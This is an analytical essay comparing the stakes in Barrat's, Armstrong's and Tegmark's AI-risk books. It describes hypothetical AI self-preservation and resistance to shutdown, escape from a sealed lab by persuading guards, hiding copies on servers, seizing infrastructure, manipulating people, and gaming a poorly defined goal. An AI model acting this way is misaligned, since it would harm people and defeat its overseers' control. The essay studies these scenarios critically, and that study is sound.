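# Cosmic futures and human extinction in three popular books on AI risk, 2013 to 2017

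## The three books and how their stakes can be compared

Between 2013 and 2017, three authors from different professions wrote books explaining to general readers why advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) is about the survival of the human species. Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014) is about whether the future will keep the things people value. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is about human life on Earth and the settlement of the cosmos over billions of years. All three describe machines that outthink people, but they differ on the stakes, meaning what would be lost or gained, by whom, and over what span of time.

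That difference affects who has reason to listen. Someone who doubts that people will ever leave the solar system can dismiss a warning that depends on it, but still has reason to heed a warning about being killed.

### The books and their authors

Barrat is a documentary filmmaker who has written and produced films for National Geographic, Discovery and PBS. The trade publisher Thomas Dunne Books published *Our Final Invention* on 1 October 2013. The hardback has 336 pages and the later paperback 352. He says he wrote it "to warn you that artificial intelligence could drive mankind into extinction", and he makes the case largely through profiles of people who build AI or worry about it. Seth Baum reviewed the book for Scientific American that October, also under the title *Our Final Invention*. He calls it "no dense academic text" and credits its plain style to Barrat's years in television.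 Macmillan later reprinted part of the first chapter in a textbook for students to analyze Barrat's argument.

Armstrong is a mathematician by training and was a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute when he wrote *Smarter Than Us*. The book was commissioned and published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the theory of artificial superintelligence. MIRI announced it in *New eBook* in February 2014, and a paperback followed in May. It is much the shortest of the three books. MIRI suggested a price of $2.99 but let buyers pay any amount, including nothing, and put all proceeds into its own research. The sales description opens with an instruction to forget "lumbering Terminators", which suggests an audience that knew AI mostly from films. MIRI had an obvious interest in persuading that audience,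 though this does not make Armstrong's arguments any better or worse. His research at Oxford covered decision theory, the risks of AI and the long-term potential of intelligent life, so he knew the cosmic material well when he chose what to put in a popular book.

Tegmark is a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the effects of powerful technologies. He dedicated *Life 3.0* to the institute's team. Alfred A. Knopf published the book in the United States in August 2017, and Allen Lane published it in Britain. Publishers Weekly listed the American hardback at 384 pages. The book has a fictional prelude, eight chapters and an epilogue. Several chapters are ordered by how far ahead they look. Chapter 3 covers the near future, chapter 5 the next 10,000 years, and chapter 6, "Our Cosmic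 Endowment", the next billion years and beyond. Tegmark addresses anyone willing to say what future they would like, and he closes the prelude by asking readers how they would write the ending.

The three authors had some contacts in common. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, endorsed Barrat's book, and MIRI released Armstrong's the following February. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also endorsed Barrat's book, and Tegmark thanks him for comments on parts of his manuscript. The three authors' agreement that advanced AI could end badly therefore does not amount to three independent judgments. Their disagreement about the stakes is probably more informative, since shared contacts would tend to make their views more alike.

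### Machine intelligence and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. A chess computer is not an AGI because it can only play chess. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Barrat abbreviates it as ASI and imagines one "a thousand times more intelligent" than any human. The phrase conveys a wide gap, but no existing scale of intelligence gives it a definite meaning.

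The usual argument for expecting superintelligence soon after AGI comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Barrat's title echoes that conclusion, and the fictional engineers in Tegmark's prelude act on it.

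Good's premises fall short of his conclusion, because they show that improvement could continue but not how fast or how far. In Barrat's opening scenario, an AI rewrites its own program every few minutes and gains 3 per cent each time. At that rate a thousandfold gain takes about 234 rewrites, which fit into the two days he allows if each takes twelve minutes. But if each rewrite brought only half the gain of the one before, the total gain would never exceed about 6 per cent. An explosion needs the returns to hold up from one rewrite to the next, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee that they will.

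Good also gave the argument human stakes, opening the paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He was writing during the Cold War and hoped that better thinking would rescue people from dangers they had created. He added a proviso to the line about the last invention, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his seventh chapter, that people who quote the passage tend to leave out both the opening sentence and the proviso.

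Barrat travelled to Virginia, where Good had spent the second half of his career, and obtained an autobiographical note that Good had written in 1998. In it Good said he now suspected that the word "survival" in his first sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would prevent people from stopping a takeover by machines. This private note is weak evidence about what machines will do, but it shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion is compatible with either survival or extinction, since Good kept the idea while reversing his view of where it led.

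### Extinction, existential risk and the reachable universe

Extinction means the death of all human beings. Existential risk is a wider term that covers both the risk of extinction and the risk of permanently losing most of the future's potential value. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a version of the definition that many later writers use. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) described an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

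His wording leaves room for two awkward cases. People might survive under conditions that rule out any better future, which would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Or machines might outlive every human being and flourish, so that intelligent life that began on Earth would continue. Whether its potential had been curtailed would then depend on what one thinks of the machines. An author who fears for "humanity" may mean human bodies, human values or minds of any kind that descend from us.

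The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy in space that life from Earth could in principle reach and use. In 2003 Bostrom wrote of a "great common endowment" that was running down as stars heat "empty rooms". He based a moral argument on the number of people it could support. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, to hold about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run some 10³⁸ simulated people at once, so each century of delay in settling it would lose about 10³⁸ human lives. For readers who dislike counting simulations, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay. Bostrom concluded that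 whether settlement happens at all matters far more than when, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or slow down settlement by years or decades at most. By his reckoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

The astronomical estimates in this argument can be wrong by many powers of ten without changing the result, as Bostrom says. The result depends more on his ethical assumptions that each additional good life adds value however many others there are, and that lives in the distant future count for roughly as much as lives now. He allows some leeway on both, but a reader who rejects them outright has no reason to accept the conclusion. The paper's title strictly refers to the value lost through delay, though writers often use the phrase for what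 would be lost through extinction, as the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes.

### Four questions for each book

To compare the books, a reader can ask the same things of each author:

- What is lost?
- Who loses it?
- Over what span of time?
- Is the passage a premise of the warning, an illustration of it, or a source of hope?

Answers to the first question include existing lives, control over events, the things that make a life worth living, and lives that would otherwise have begun. An author can fear losing any of these without fearing the loss of the rest. For example, if an AI kept everyone fed and safe but gave them no say in anything, people would lose control of their future without anyone dying.

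The size of the loss, and what people ought to do about it, can depend on who loses. Bostrom considered a person-affecting view, on which people have duties mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway, and no duty to bring more people into being. On that view, sudden extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years of life from each of some six billion people. Bostrom called this a large disaster, but one comparable with poverty, hunger and disease, so it would not override every other concern. However, medical advances might let some people now alive live long enough to enjoy the settled universe themselves, and he thought it unwarranted to put the chance below about 1 per cent. That chance would give them an astronomical stake too, but also a reason to hurry, because they might die of old age first, whereas someone who counts all possible future lives equally should always choose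 safety over speed.

How far ahead a book looks matters partly because confidence in a prediction should fall as it reaches further into the future. Barrat's publisher advertised human-level AI in "as little as a decade", soon enough that readers could expect to see the claim tested. An author who bases a warning on a claim about the next billion years asks for more trust, because nobody alive can test it.

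The last question is the easiest to get wrong, because galaxies are memorable and a reader may mistake them for the main point. Suppose an engineer reports that a dam is cracked and that its failure would drown the town below, then adds that the townspeople's descendants might one day have settled other galaxies. The case for repairs is just as strong without the addition, which only illustrates how much a death can cut off. Now suppose the valley is empty and the repairs cost more than the land is worth, but she urges them anyway because the valley holds the only site from which people could ever launch ships to other stars. Here the galaxies are a premise, because she has no case without them. If she wrote only that a sound dam might someday power such ships, she would be expressing a hope, which is a reason to want the dam to work but not evidence about whether it is safe.

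By this test, Bostrom's paper uses the cosmos as a premise. Without a settled universe, the argument loses both the lives not yet begun and the chance that people now living might share in that future, leaving only the 40 years that each living person would lose. An author can write a whole chapter on distant galaxies to illustrate a warning that doesn't depend on them, or rest the entire argument on a single sentence about them.

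The comparison draws on different amounts of each book. For Barrat, it uses all of chapter 1 (released with his publisher's authorisation), a long excerpt from chapter 7, and a table of contents listing sixteen chapters. MIRI put Armstrong's full text online for free, so readers can check any quotation in context. For Tegmark, the publisher's sample contains the complete prelude and a table of contents that names the sections of every chapter. Headings show what an author covered and in what order, but not how he argued. Excerpts are good evidence of what an author wrote but much weaker evidence that he left something out. Chapter 1 is enough to establish that Barrat warns of human extinction, but showing that he never appeals to a cosmic future would require all sixteen chapters.

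## Human survival in Our Final Invention

Barrat's first chapter, "The Busy Child", tells a story about an AI that starts out in a sealed laboratory and ends by killing everyone on Earth. The story carries an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build machines as intelligent as themselves, and those machines will soon become far more intelligent.
2. A machine has no morals unless its builders give it some, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.
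3. Whatever its goal, a sufficiently intelligent machine will also develop drives, such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources.
4. Those drives may not be compatible with human survival, and people could not stop a machine that acted on them.
5. The machine would not have to hate anyone, because indifference would be enough.

Barrat concludes from this that AI could drive humanity to extinction, and that this is "not just possible, but likely" unless people start preparing very carefully. None of the five steps refers to other planets or distant generations.

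### The Busy Child

The AI of the chapter's title runs on a computer with a speed of 36.8 petaflops (36.8 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second), which Barrat puts at about twice the speed of a human brain. By Bostrom's 2003 figure, the computer would be a little over a third as fast as a brain. These estimates differ so much that the comparison adds little to the argument, which depends far more on the AI's ability to rewrite itself.

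Before the story begins, the AI has absorbed a vast store of human knowledge from the Internet. Its makers expect an intelligence explosion, so they disconnect the computer from every network. After the AI has spent two days rewriting its own code, they may be wondering whether they should have programmed friendliness into it. Barrat thinks it is probably too late. A machine pursuing a goal would let programmers change its code only if it were certain the changes would help it reach that goal, and a new concern for people might well get in the way.

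Barrat sees no reason to expect machines to become friendly on their own. Machine intelligence, unlike human intelligence, will not evolve in surroundings that reward empathy, and a machine will feel gratitude to its makers only if someone programs it to. He also rejects the assumption, common in films, that a superintelligent machine would be homicidal. He compares this to the way people name hurricanes and get angry at them, although a hurricane isn't trying to kill anybody.

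Writing morals into a machine is hard, though perhaps not impossible. Barrat's example is the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which tell a robot first not to harm people, then to obey them, then to protect itself. In Asimov's story "Runaround", a robot walks in circles because an order conflicts with its own safety, and engineers have to risk their lives to rescue it. Barrat adds that words such as "injure" are too vague. In Smithsonian magazine's interview *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, he said that moral norms also differ between cultures and change over time.

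To explain why a sealed room might not hold the AI, Barrat asks readers to imagine waking up in a prison guarded by talking mice. A prisoner could offer them a recipe for a wonderful cheese torte, or a much longer life. The cleverest offer might be protection from the cats, who are no doubt building a superintelligence of their own. The AI could also copy itself and have the copies rehearse hundreds of approaches, and it has to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one escape in a hundred attempts would be about 63 per cent. This figure only illustrates how a small risk adds up, since real guards might grow warier after each trick they caught, or more tired.

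Once free, the AI hides copies of itself on other people's servers and takes control of electricity, water and communications. Barrat then supposes that it persuades people to build molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that take matter apart and rebuild it atom by atom. The assemblers and their copies keep copying themselves, and soon they are converting everything on Earth into material the AI can use. The waste heat burns up the biosphere, so any people the assemblers have not taken apart burn or suffocate.

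Barrat says that assemblers copying themselves every minute and a half would number more than 68 billion after ten hours, but at that speed they would reach 68 billion in 54 minutes, after 36 doublings. Ten hours would be right if each doubling took about 17 minutes. The error does not affect the argument, since any steady doubling would soon exhaust the planet. It matters more whether such assemblers can exist, and whether they could find enough energy and suitable material to keep doubling. Barrat offers them as one example of what a superintelligence might do, but without them the chapter has no clear account of how *everyone* dies. Losing power and water would kill a huge number of people, but some would probably survive. Barrat says only that nuclear weapons could kill "most" of the world's inhabitants.

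### Mice, monkeys and indifference

Barrat illustrates the fifth step with the way people treat animals. He says that people are hundreds of times smarter than field mice and share about 90 per cent of their DNA with them, yet farmers plow under the mice's dens without consulting them. Researchers crush the heads of laboratory monkeys to learn about sports injuries. Neither group hates the animals. He argues that a superintelligent machine could likewise find a use for our molecules that doesn't involve keeping us alive.

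The comparison with mice and monkeys is a good argument that a machine could harm people without holding a grudge, but it is much weaker as evidence for extinction. Field mice have survived thousands of years of plowing, and laboratories that want monkeys have a reason to maintain the supply. If machines treated people as people treat these animals, many people would suffer and die, but the human species might survive.

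A December 2013 review of the book, Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), makes a comparison that fits extinction better. Every member of the genus *Homo* less intelligent than modern humans has died out, though the reviewer grants that whether Neanderthals were less intelligent is debatable. This comparison also has a gap, because the disappearance of a less intelligent relative does not prove that the more intelligent one caused it. To get from careless harm to everyone's death, Barrat has to show that a machine would keep taking resources until none were left for people. He draws his reasons for expecting this from the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

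### Omohundro's drives

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that an AI with harmless goals can still do harm unless its designers take great care. Barrat takes four drives from Omohundro: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The same four appear in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). A drive here is a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. It need not involve feeling, and nobody has to program it in.

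Omohundro's favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. He assumes that the robot is rational in the economist's sense, meaning that it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone unplugs it. Cutting the risk of unplugging by one percentage point then adds ten expected wins, so the robot will do it if it gives up fewer than ten wins by doing so. It would give no weight to injuring the person reaching for the plug, because its utility function (the rule that scores outcomes) counts only chess.

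The drive to gain resources follows from the same calculation. Omohundro (2013) explains in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Where others hold the resources, such a system will try to get them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". A machine no stronger than those around it might well stick to trade, but Barrat's machine is a thousand times more intelligent than anyone it could trade with, and he sees little reason to think it would keep a bargain.

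Barrat also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, who said that an AI would neither hate people nor love them, but could find another use for their atoms. Taken literally, a machine short of atoms would gain almost nothing by starting with people. Some 6.9 billion people (Barrat's figure) at about 60 kilograms each weigh roughly 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than one part in ten trillion of the Earth's mass. People are in far more danger from losing what they live on, such as farmland, fresh water and a bearable temperature. In Barrat's scenario, the heat kills anyone the assemblers miss. The late Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the same point with a machine that consumes the Earth to build computers for proving a theorem.

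Self-preservation could also lead to human deaths, and more directly. In passages from the later chapters that readers quote on Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, Barrat suggests that a machine with resources to spare might attack threats before they appeared. Since it could expect to exist indefinitely, it might act now against a danger a thousand years away. People would always be a possible threat, because they might someday switch it off or build a rival. This would explain human extinction better than the comparison with field mice does, because it gives the machine a reason to kill people in particular, even if it doesn't hate them.

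Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, questioned the drives in the New Yorker when the book came out. He wrote that the AI of the time showed no tendency to preserve itself or gather resources, but he conceded that machines' goals could change as they became smarter and thought Barrat was right to raise the question. Omohundro's theory was about smarter machines, ones that could work out what would help or hinder their goals. A chess program that cannot represent being unplugged will not try to prevent it. The behavior of AI in 2013 could therefore neither confirm nor refute the theory, and Barrat's readers had to judge the drives on reasoning alone.

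*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, raises a different doubt. A machine finds its actions by searching through a set of options, and a chess program's options are chess moves. If people taught chess to a military drone that could already identify and kill combatants, they should not be surprised when it killed its opponent, since they had put killing among its options. The post also questions whether a completely general set of options makes sense. This argument works well against Omohundro's chess robot, which he gives an understanding of murder and bank robbery that chess does not require. It works less well against AGI, because people also have no list of every possible action and still think of robbing banks.

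Others have doubted that a highly intelligent machine would stay amoral. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, because ethics is an "attractor" for capable agents. Barrat's point about evolution is a partial reply. Cooperation benefits creatures of similar strength who meet repeatedly, and a machine a thousand times more intelligent than everyone else would not be in that position.

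Omohundro's own definition also limits what follows from the drives. They operate unless something contradicts them, and he recommends adding "prosocial" terms to a machine's utility function, backed by laws and enforcement. The drives therefore explain why careless design is dangerous, but whether people die still depends on how many designers are careless and how careless they are.

### From possible to likely

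Barrat claims that extinction is likely if people build superintelligence without adequate preparation, though the first chapter gives no numerical probability. The overall likelihood also depends on whether people will prepare, and Barrat is pessimistic about that. In the Smithsonian interview he describes a race among companies and governments, driven mainly by profit, in which nobody wants to share secrets with competitors. He proposes a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s, where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, and an international body modelled on the nuclear inspectorate. He also mentions Omohundro's idea of building AI in stages, with each provably safe system helping to build the next.

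This confidence is in some tension with another part of the chapter, which discusses whether anyone could trust a superintelligence. Barrat says there that any behaviour people might imagine for it is potentially as true as any other. If that were right, nobody could call extinction likely. The drives could resolve this tension, because it is possible to predict a subgoal without knowing the final goal or the method, just as someone playing a chess champion can be fairly sure of losing without foreseeing a single move. But the prediction is then only as reliable as the theory of drives.

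Baum, who disclosed that he knew Barrat and advised MIRI without pay, was not sure that AI would be as transformative as Barrat expects, but he thought the possibility alone justified serious attention. He noted that NASA and others track asteroids, and he considered a major AI event much more probable than a major asteroid impact. This argument makes the warning easier to defend, because Barrat no longer has to show that extinction is likely. Baum was more critical of the book's remedies, which by his count fill only about half a chapter. That is too little for a book whose main claim depends on whether people prepare.

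*James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"* (John, 2016) is a less friendly review, written by a self-described layman for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. John agreed that AI is coming, that nobody knows quite how it will work and that it could be disastrous, but he objected to how Barrat argues. He thought Barrat presented the book as an investigation while arguing for a conclusion he had already reached, and suggested that a better title would begin "Humanity Is Doomed". That title omits Barrat's condition, but some of the lines John quotes from later in the book nearly omit it too, including one in which Barrat imagines people avoiding an intelligence explosion "by some fluke". John also pointed out that Barrat calls a machine's discovery that it lives in a simulation "horrifying", after warning readers not to imagine machines with human feelings.

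A biased author can still be right, so none of this shows that a premise is false. But it gives readers a reason to look for people who disagree with Barrat instead of relying on the interviews he selected. John also opens his review with a remark by the writer Sam Hughes that destroying the world may be harder than people have been led to believe. John does not develop the remark, and Hughes was writing about how to destroy the planet itself. Killing every human being would be much easier than that, though still hard, for the reason already given about survivors.

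Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known optimist about superintelligence, would reject the idea that people and machines must be separate, because he expects people to merge with AI, first through brain implants and eventually by moving their minds into computers. Superintelligence would then be partly human and, in theory, safe. Barrat answered in the Smithsonian interview that people are not reliably safe themselves, and that raising the intelligence of a creature with a biological basis for aggression could make it more aggressive.

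### Matter beyond Earth

The first chapter mentions space in half a sentence. After the assemblers have turned the world into programmable matter, the AI could make this matter into computer processors, or into spaceships if it "decides to colonize the universe". By then everyone is dead or dying. The spaceships show how much a superintelligence could do with the Earth's material, and Barrat does not say that people have lost a future in space. In the interview, space exploration is one of three goals that someone might give a machine, along with playing chess and picking stocks.

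Barrat's sources and reviewers extend the same concern further into space than he does here. They describe machines expanding through the cosmos, which makes the machines look more dangerous. Omohundro reasons that most resources are in space, so a system with the resource drive will try to explore it and reach each region first. Baum illustrates the danger with an AI that converts the galaxy into a computer for calculating chess moves. The Fourmilab review describes a superintelligence spreading to every habitable part of the galaxy within a few hundred million years, and raises the possibility that machines built by other, extinct civilisations may already be on their way here. It is unclear whether that passage reports Barrat's ideas or adds to them.

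The other fifteen chapters could still contain a passage about the future in space that humanity would lose. But Baum, John and the Fourmilab reviewer all describe a book about AI killing people, and at least one of them would probably have mentioned such a passage if it were central to the warning.

*Our Final Invention* can fairly be called a book about survival, though it has other earthly worries too. Barrat told Smithsonian that people steer the future because they are the smartest creatures on the planet, and that smarter machines would steer it instead. People could lose control in this way without anyone dying. He also warns of bad outcomes for people who survive. An AI told to keep someone safe might lock them in their home, and one told to make them happy might put them on life support and stimulate the pleasure centers of their brain. Other harms would come before AGI, including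 crimes, accidents and autonomous weapons, which he expects to fall hardest on soldiers from poor countries.

### Dates and the people alive to see them

Barrat expects human-level AI soon, "perhaps within your lifetime", and in the Smithsonian interview he asked readers to imagine it arriving as early as his publisher had advertised, in "as little as a decade". The date matters a good deal for how much life a reader stands to lose. A reader with 40 years left, the average that Bostrom assumed, loses 30 years if everyone dies in 10 years' time, 10 if it happens in 30, and none if it happens in 50. Someone concerned with a civilisation lasting billions of years would barely notice the difference between those dates.

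This holds for a reader thinking of herself or of people now alive. The people alive in 50 years would have just as much to lose as she does today, and a parent or grandparent may care about them deeply. But how soon AGI might arrive also affects what anyone should do. If it might be ten years away, careful preparation has to start at once, even if that means making some mistakes, whereas people would have time to learn more first if it were a century away. Baum used this point when he compared AI with climate change. He thought the worst effects of climate change would take centuries to arrive, and a transformative AI within a few decades could make them irrelevant.

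Barrat and the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel polled people who had attended AGI-11, a 2011 conference on AGI. Mills summarises the results in *AGI-11 survey* for AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI. More than 200 people had registered for the conference, and 60 answered two questions by email. Nearly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, and nearly 90 per cent expected it before 2100. About 85 per cent thought it would be a net positive for humankind.

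The poll is informal, and it probably overstates how soon the wider field expected AGI, since people at an AGI conference are likely to think it achievable. Fewer than a third of those registered replied, and each respondent used their own definition of AGI. Many complained about the choice of answers. In an earlier survey by Baum and others, 21 people at the 2009 conference gave similar dates. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent put a 50 per cent chance on AI passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human one) by 2040. Baum said in his review that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover.

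The poll supports Barrat's view of timing but weakens his case about the outcome, because five in six of the people building AGI, or hoping to, expected it to do good. It is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because the second question allowed only "true" or "false". A respondent who saw a 20 per cent chance of extinction and an 80 per cent chance of wonderful benefits could reasonably have answered "true". Barrat could also reply that his warning is about builders who are not worried enough. But it would be hard to justify treating their optimism as a symptom of the problem while accepting their dates without question.

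The decade Barrat asked readers to imagine ended in 2023. He wrote "as little as", so this was the early end of a range, and the lack of AGI by then would not refute him. Expert forecasts in 2026 still vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039. The definition is demanding, since AGI must be able to do at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in an occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. On those dates, many of Barrat's first readers and most of their children would live to see AGI.

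### The 2023 preface and the 2025 book

A second edition of *Our Final Invention* came out in 2023 with a new preface. Barrat was glad that many researchers now agreed with warnings like his, but he wrote that he was frightened. Companies had since developed large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, and released them to the public without, in his view, adequate control. In his 2013 story, the makers disconnect the AI from the network before the danger starts, and much of the chapter is about how it might persuade them to let it out, which an AI already on the Internet would not need to do.

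St. Martin's Press published his next book, *The Intelligence Explosion: When AI Beats Humans at Everything*, in September 2025. It deals with the rise of generative AI and its present and possible effects on humanity. The San Francisco Chronicle covered it together with another new book and described both in the headline as foretelling doom. Between 2013 and 2025 Barrat's subject moved from a machine that nobody had built to products that people were using every day. His main concern still seems to have been the danger to human beings on Earth, though he could now describe more of that danger as already present.

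## The loss of human values in Smarter Than Us

Barrat's machine kills people because they are in its way, but Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* is more concerned with an AI that ruins the future by carrying out its orders. In a sentence that readers have posted on Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*, Armstrong gives his main claims, starting with the claim that human-level AIs are plausible and could become extremely powerful. He says that programming them safely would require solving many problems in ethics and mathematics, and that people have nowhere near enough expertise to do that yet. He makes this case in eleven short chapters and doesn't claim that it is original. A reply to *“Smarter than us” is out!*, the book's announcement on the discussion site LessWrong, told regular readers to expect "a collection of the usual arguments", plus a short story.

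### The Terminator and the laptop

*Smarter Than Us* opens with a story in which Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, takes "inexplicable fright" at another AI and sends a robot assassin, the Terminator, back in time to destroy it. The target is a simple program on a laptop in a university IT department. Someone has propped open the department's "high-security entrance" with a fire extinguisher. In the opening paragraphs, which IEET reprinted, the Terminator considers the mission a waste of time, but its programming won't let it say so. It machine-guns the whole place to maintain its image, until only the laptop is left to shoot. The program outwits the Terminator despite having no body or weapons.

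Armstrong thinks people fear the wrong kind of machine. A Terminator is tall, strong and aggressive, like the lions and bears that frightened our ancestors, and he calls such a robot "nothing but an armed and armored bear". People learned to deal with bears by outsmarting them, but they have no experience of an opponent cleverer than themselves.

The story illustrates this but can't be evidence for it, since an author decides who wins. A program on a laptop can't stop a bullet in flight, so a Terminator that fired at once would have won. Intelligence beats strength only when there is time to use it. Barrat's sealed laboratory has the same weakness, because the AI needs guards who will listen.

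Armstrong defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition does not specify the goals, so a highly intelligent machine could have a trivial or a terrible one. It also makes part of his argument true almost by definition, because a machine that is better than people at achieving goals will usually get its way when its goals conflict with theirs. It is still uncertain whether the skills computers have been gaining, such as calculation and finding patterns, will add up to intelligence in this broad sense.

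### Handing over the steering wheel

Like Barrat, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attributed people's control of the future to their being the smartest species, and it warned that when machines become smarter, "we'll be handing them the steering wheel". In *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, an August article for general readers, Armstrong (2014) supports this by comparing people with chimpanzees. People number several billion and have industry, while chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand and use basic wooden tools. The survival of many other species now depends on whether people decide to preserve them. A species in that position may last for centuries, but it has lost control of its future.

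Armstrong puts the difference down to "a few extra neurons" and describes the human brain as not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, but it is about three times as big. Brain size also cannot be the whole explanation, because people with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years without industry. They first had to accumulate knowledge and learn to work together in large groups. This is little reassurance, because an AI could start with the knowledge that people have already written down. Armstrong adds that it could copy itself, train each copy at computer speed and join the copies into a committee with the talents of Edison, Plato, Napoleon and others.

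Armstrong describes several routes from intelligence to power. An AI might grow rich by predicting the stock market, or take over most of the world's computers by hacking them. It might give everyone a personal assistant and manipulate the planet "one human at a time". It might also run economies so well that people gradually became dependent on it, which would give it power without having to defeat anyone. Companies that let the AI make decisions could gain, and those that refused could fall behind. In a passage on Goodreads, Armstrong writes that people will be "compelled" to hand over more and more, until they make only a few key decisions themselves. An AI that could predict people's moves might influence even those decisions by manipulating whoever was supposed to be in charge.

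Armstrong grows more confident as he argues. He writes that an AI with superhuman social, technological or economic ability would "quite likely" dominate the world, and that an AI with one of these abilities at the human level would "likely" soon be superhuman. He then concludes that "we can assume" domination if even one of the abilities is programmed into a computer. But if each step had an 80 per cent chance, both together would have a 64 per cent chance, which is too low to assume. His evidence for the second step includes long division and chess, where computers soon far surpassed people. Both have exact rules and answers that a machine can check instantly, whereas a machine learning to run an economy might have to wait months to find out whether a decision had worked.

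In the conclusion, Armstrong expects the world to be dominated by "AIs or AI-empowered humans". If AI-empowered humans dominated, a few people would still have control and everyone else would have lost it to them.

People could lose control to an AI without losing anything else. If the AI shared their goals and was better at achieving them, it might bring about a better future than they would have reached alone. Handing over control is dangerous mainly because the AI's goals would then determine what happens. Armstrong therefore says that an AI should be "much, much more moral than us", since it would have power that no person has ever had. People who value governing themselves would lose something even under a benevolent AI, so it would have to be built to respect self-government, among other things.

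### How one mistake can cost almost everything

In *Smarter Than Us*, Armstrong imagines a spam filter that becomes intelligent and powerful, with the task of reducing the number of spam messages people receive. It might have all the spammers killed, shut down the Internet, or decide that the only sure method is to kill everyone. A person given the same task would understand, without being told, that they must not kill everyone. Armstrong remarks that this condition is surprisingly hard to state precisely.

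The ebook chapter *Value is Complex and Fragile* has a gentler example. A man named Niel wanted to buy a bike that day and asked his remote assistant in India to find one. Her first list covered bikes on sale all over the world. He told her the bike had to be in Oxford, and she sent a list of mostly expensive ones. When he asked for something inexpensive, she found children's bikes, and when he asked for one to fit an adult man, she found bikes that needed repair. The assistant was a human with ordinary common sense, but she still missed four conditions that Niel had thought too obvious to mention. He could keep correcting her because a useless list of bikes does no damage.

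A powerful AI might do irreversible damage on the first attempt, and MIRI argues in its description of the book that even a small gap in the AI's instructions could be ruinous. If programmers misdefine one piece of human values, "say, consciousness", they might get roughly 0 per cent of the value they intended instead of 99 per cent. This idea, known as the fragility of value, implies that the parts of value depend on one another. If each part added its own share regardless of the others, getting 99 parts out of 100 right would secure about 99 per cent of the benefit.

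Suppose an AI has enough energy to support 10,000 people, and its programmers tell it to create as much good life as it can. They list 99 things that make a life good, such as health, friendship and art, and define each one correctly. Each is worth one point per person. They also specify that only conscious beings count, because they see no value in a friendship that nobody experiences. If the AI does what they mean, it will create 10,000 people with 99 points each, for a total of 990,000.

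However, the programmers have defined a conscious being as anything that reports having feelings when asked. The AI discovers that it can build mindless imitations of people that pass this test and show every outward sign of the other 99 things. An imitation needs a hundredth of the energy of a person, so the AI can make a million of them. By its scoring they are worth 99 million points, a hundred times as much as the people, so it builds the imitations. By the programmers' standards the result is worth nothing, because nobody is there to enjoy it.

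A mistake about art would have done much less harm. The AI might have filled the place with 10,000 real people and worthless art, scoring 980,000 points, about 1 per cent below what the programmers wanted. The mistake about consciousness destroys all the value because the other values depend on consciousness.

The faulty definition did harm only because the AI was powerful enough to invent the imitations. Otherwise, 10,000 people would have been the best it could do. Armstrong's article makes the same general claim, that goals which seem safe in a weak AI can lead to extreme behaviour in a powerful one. A powerful AI can search through more options, so it is more likely to find one the programmers never considered.

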